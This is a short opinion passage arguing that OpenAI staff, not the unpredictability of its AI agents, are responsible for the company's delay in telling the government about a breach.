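Ordinary standards of responsibility apply to OpenAI's delay in telling the government about the breach. People at the company chose when to report it, and the agents' unpredictability does not excuse that decision.
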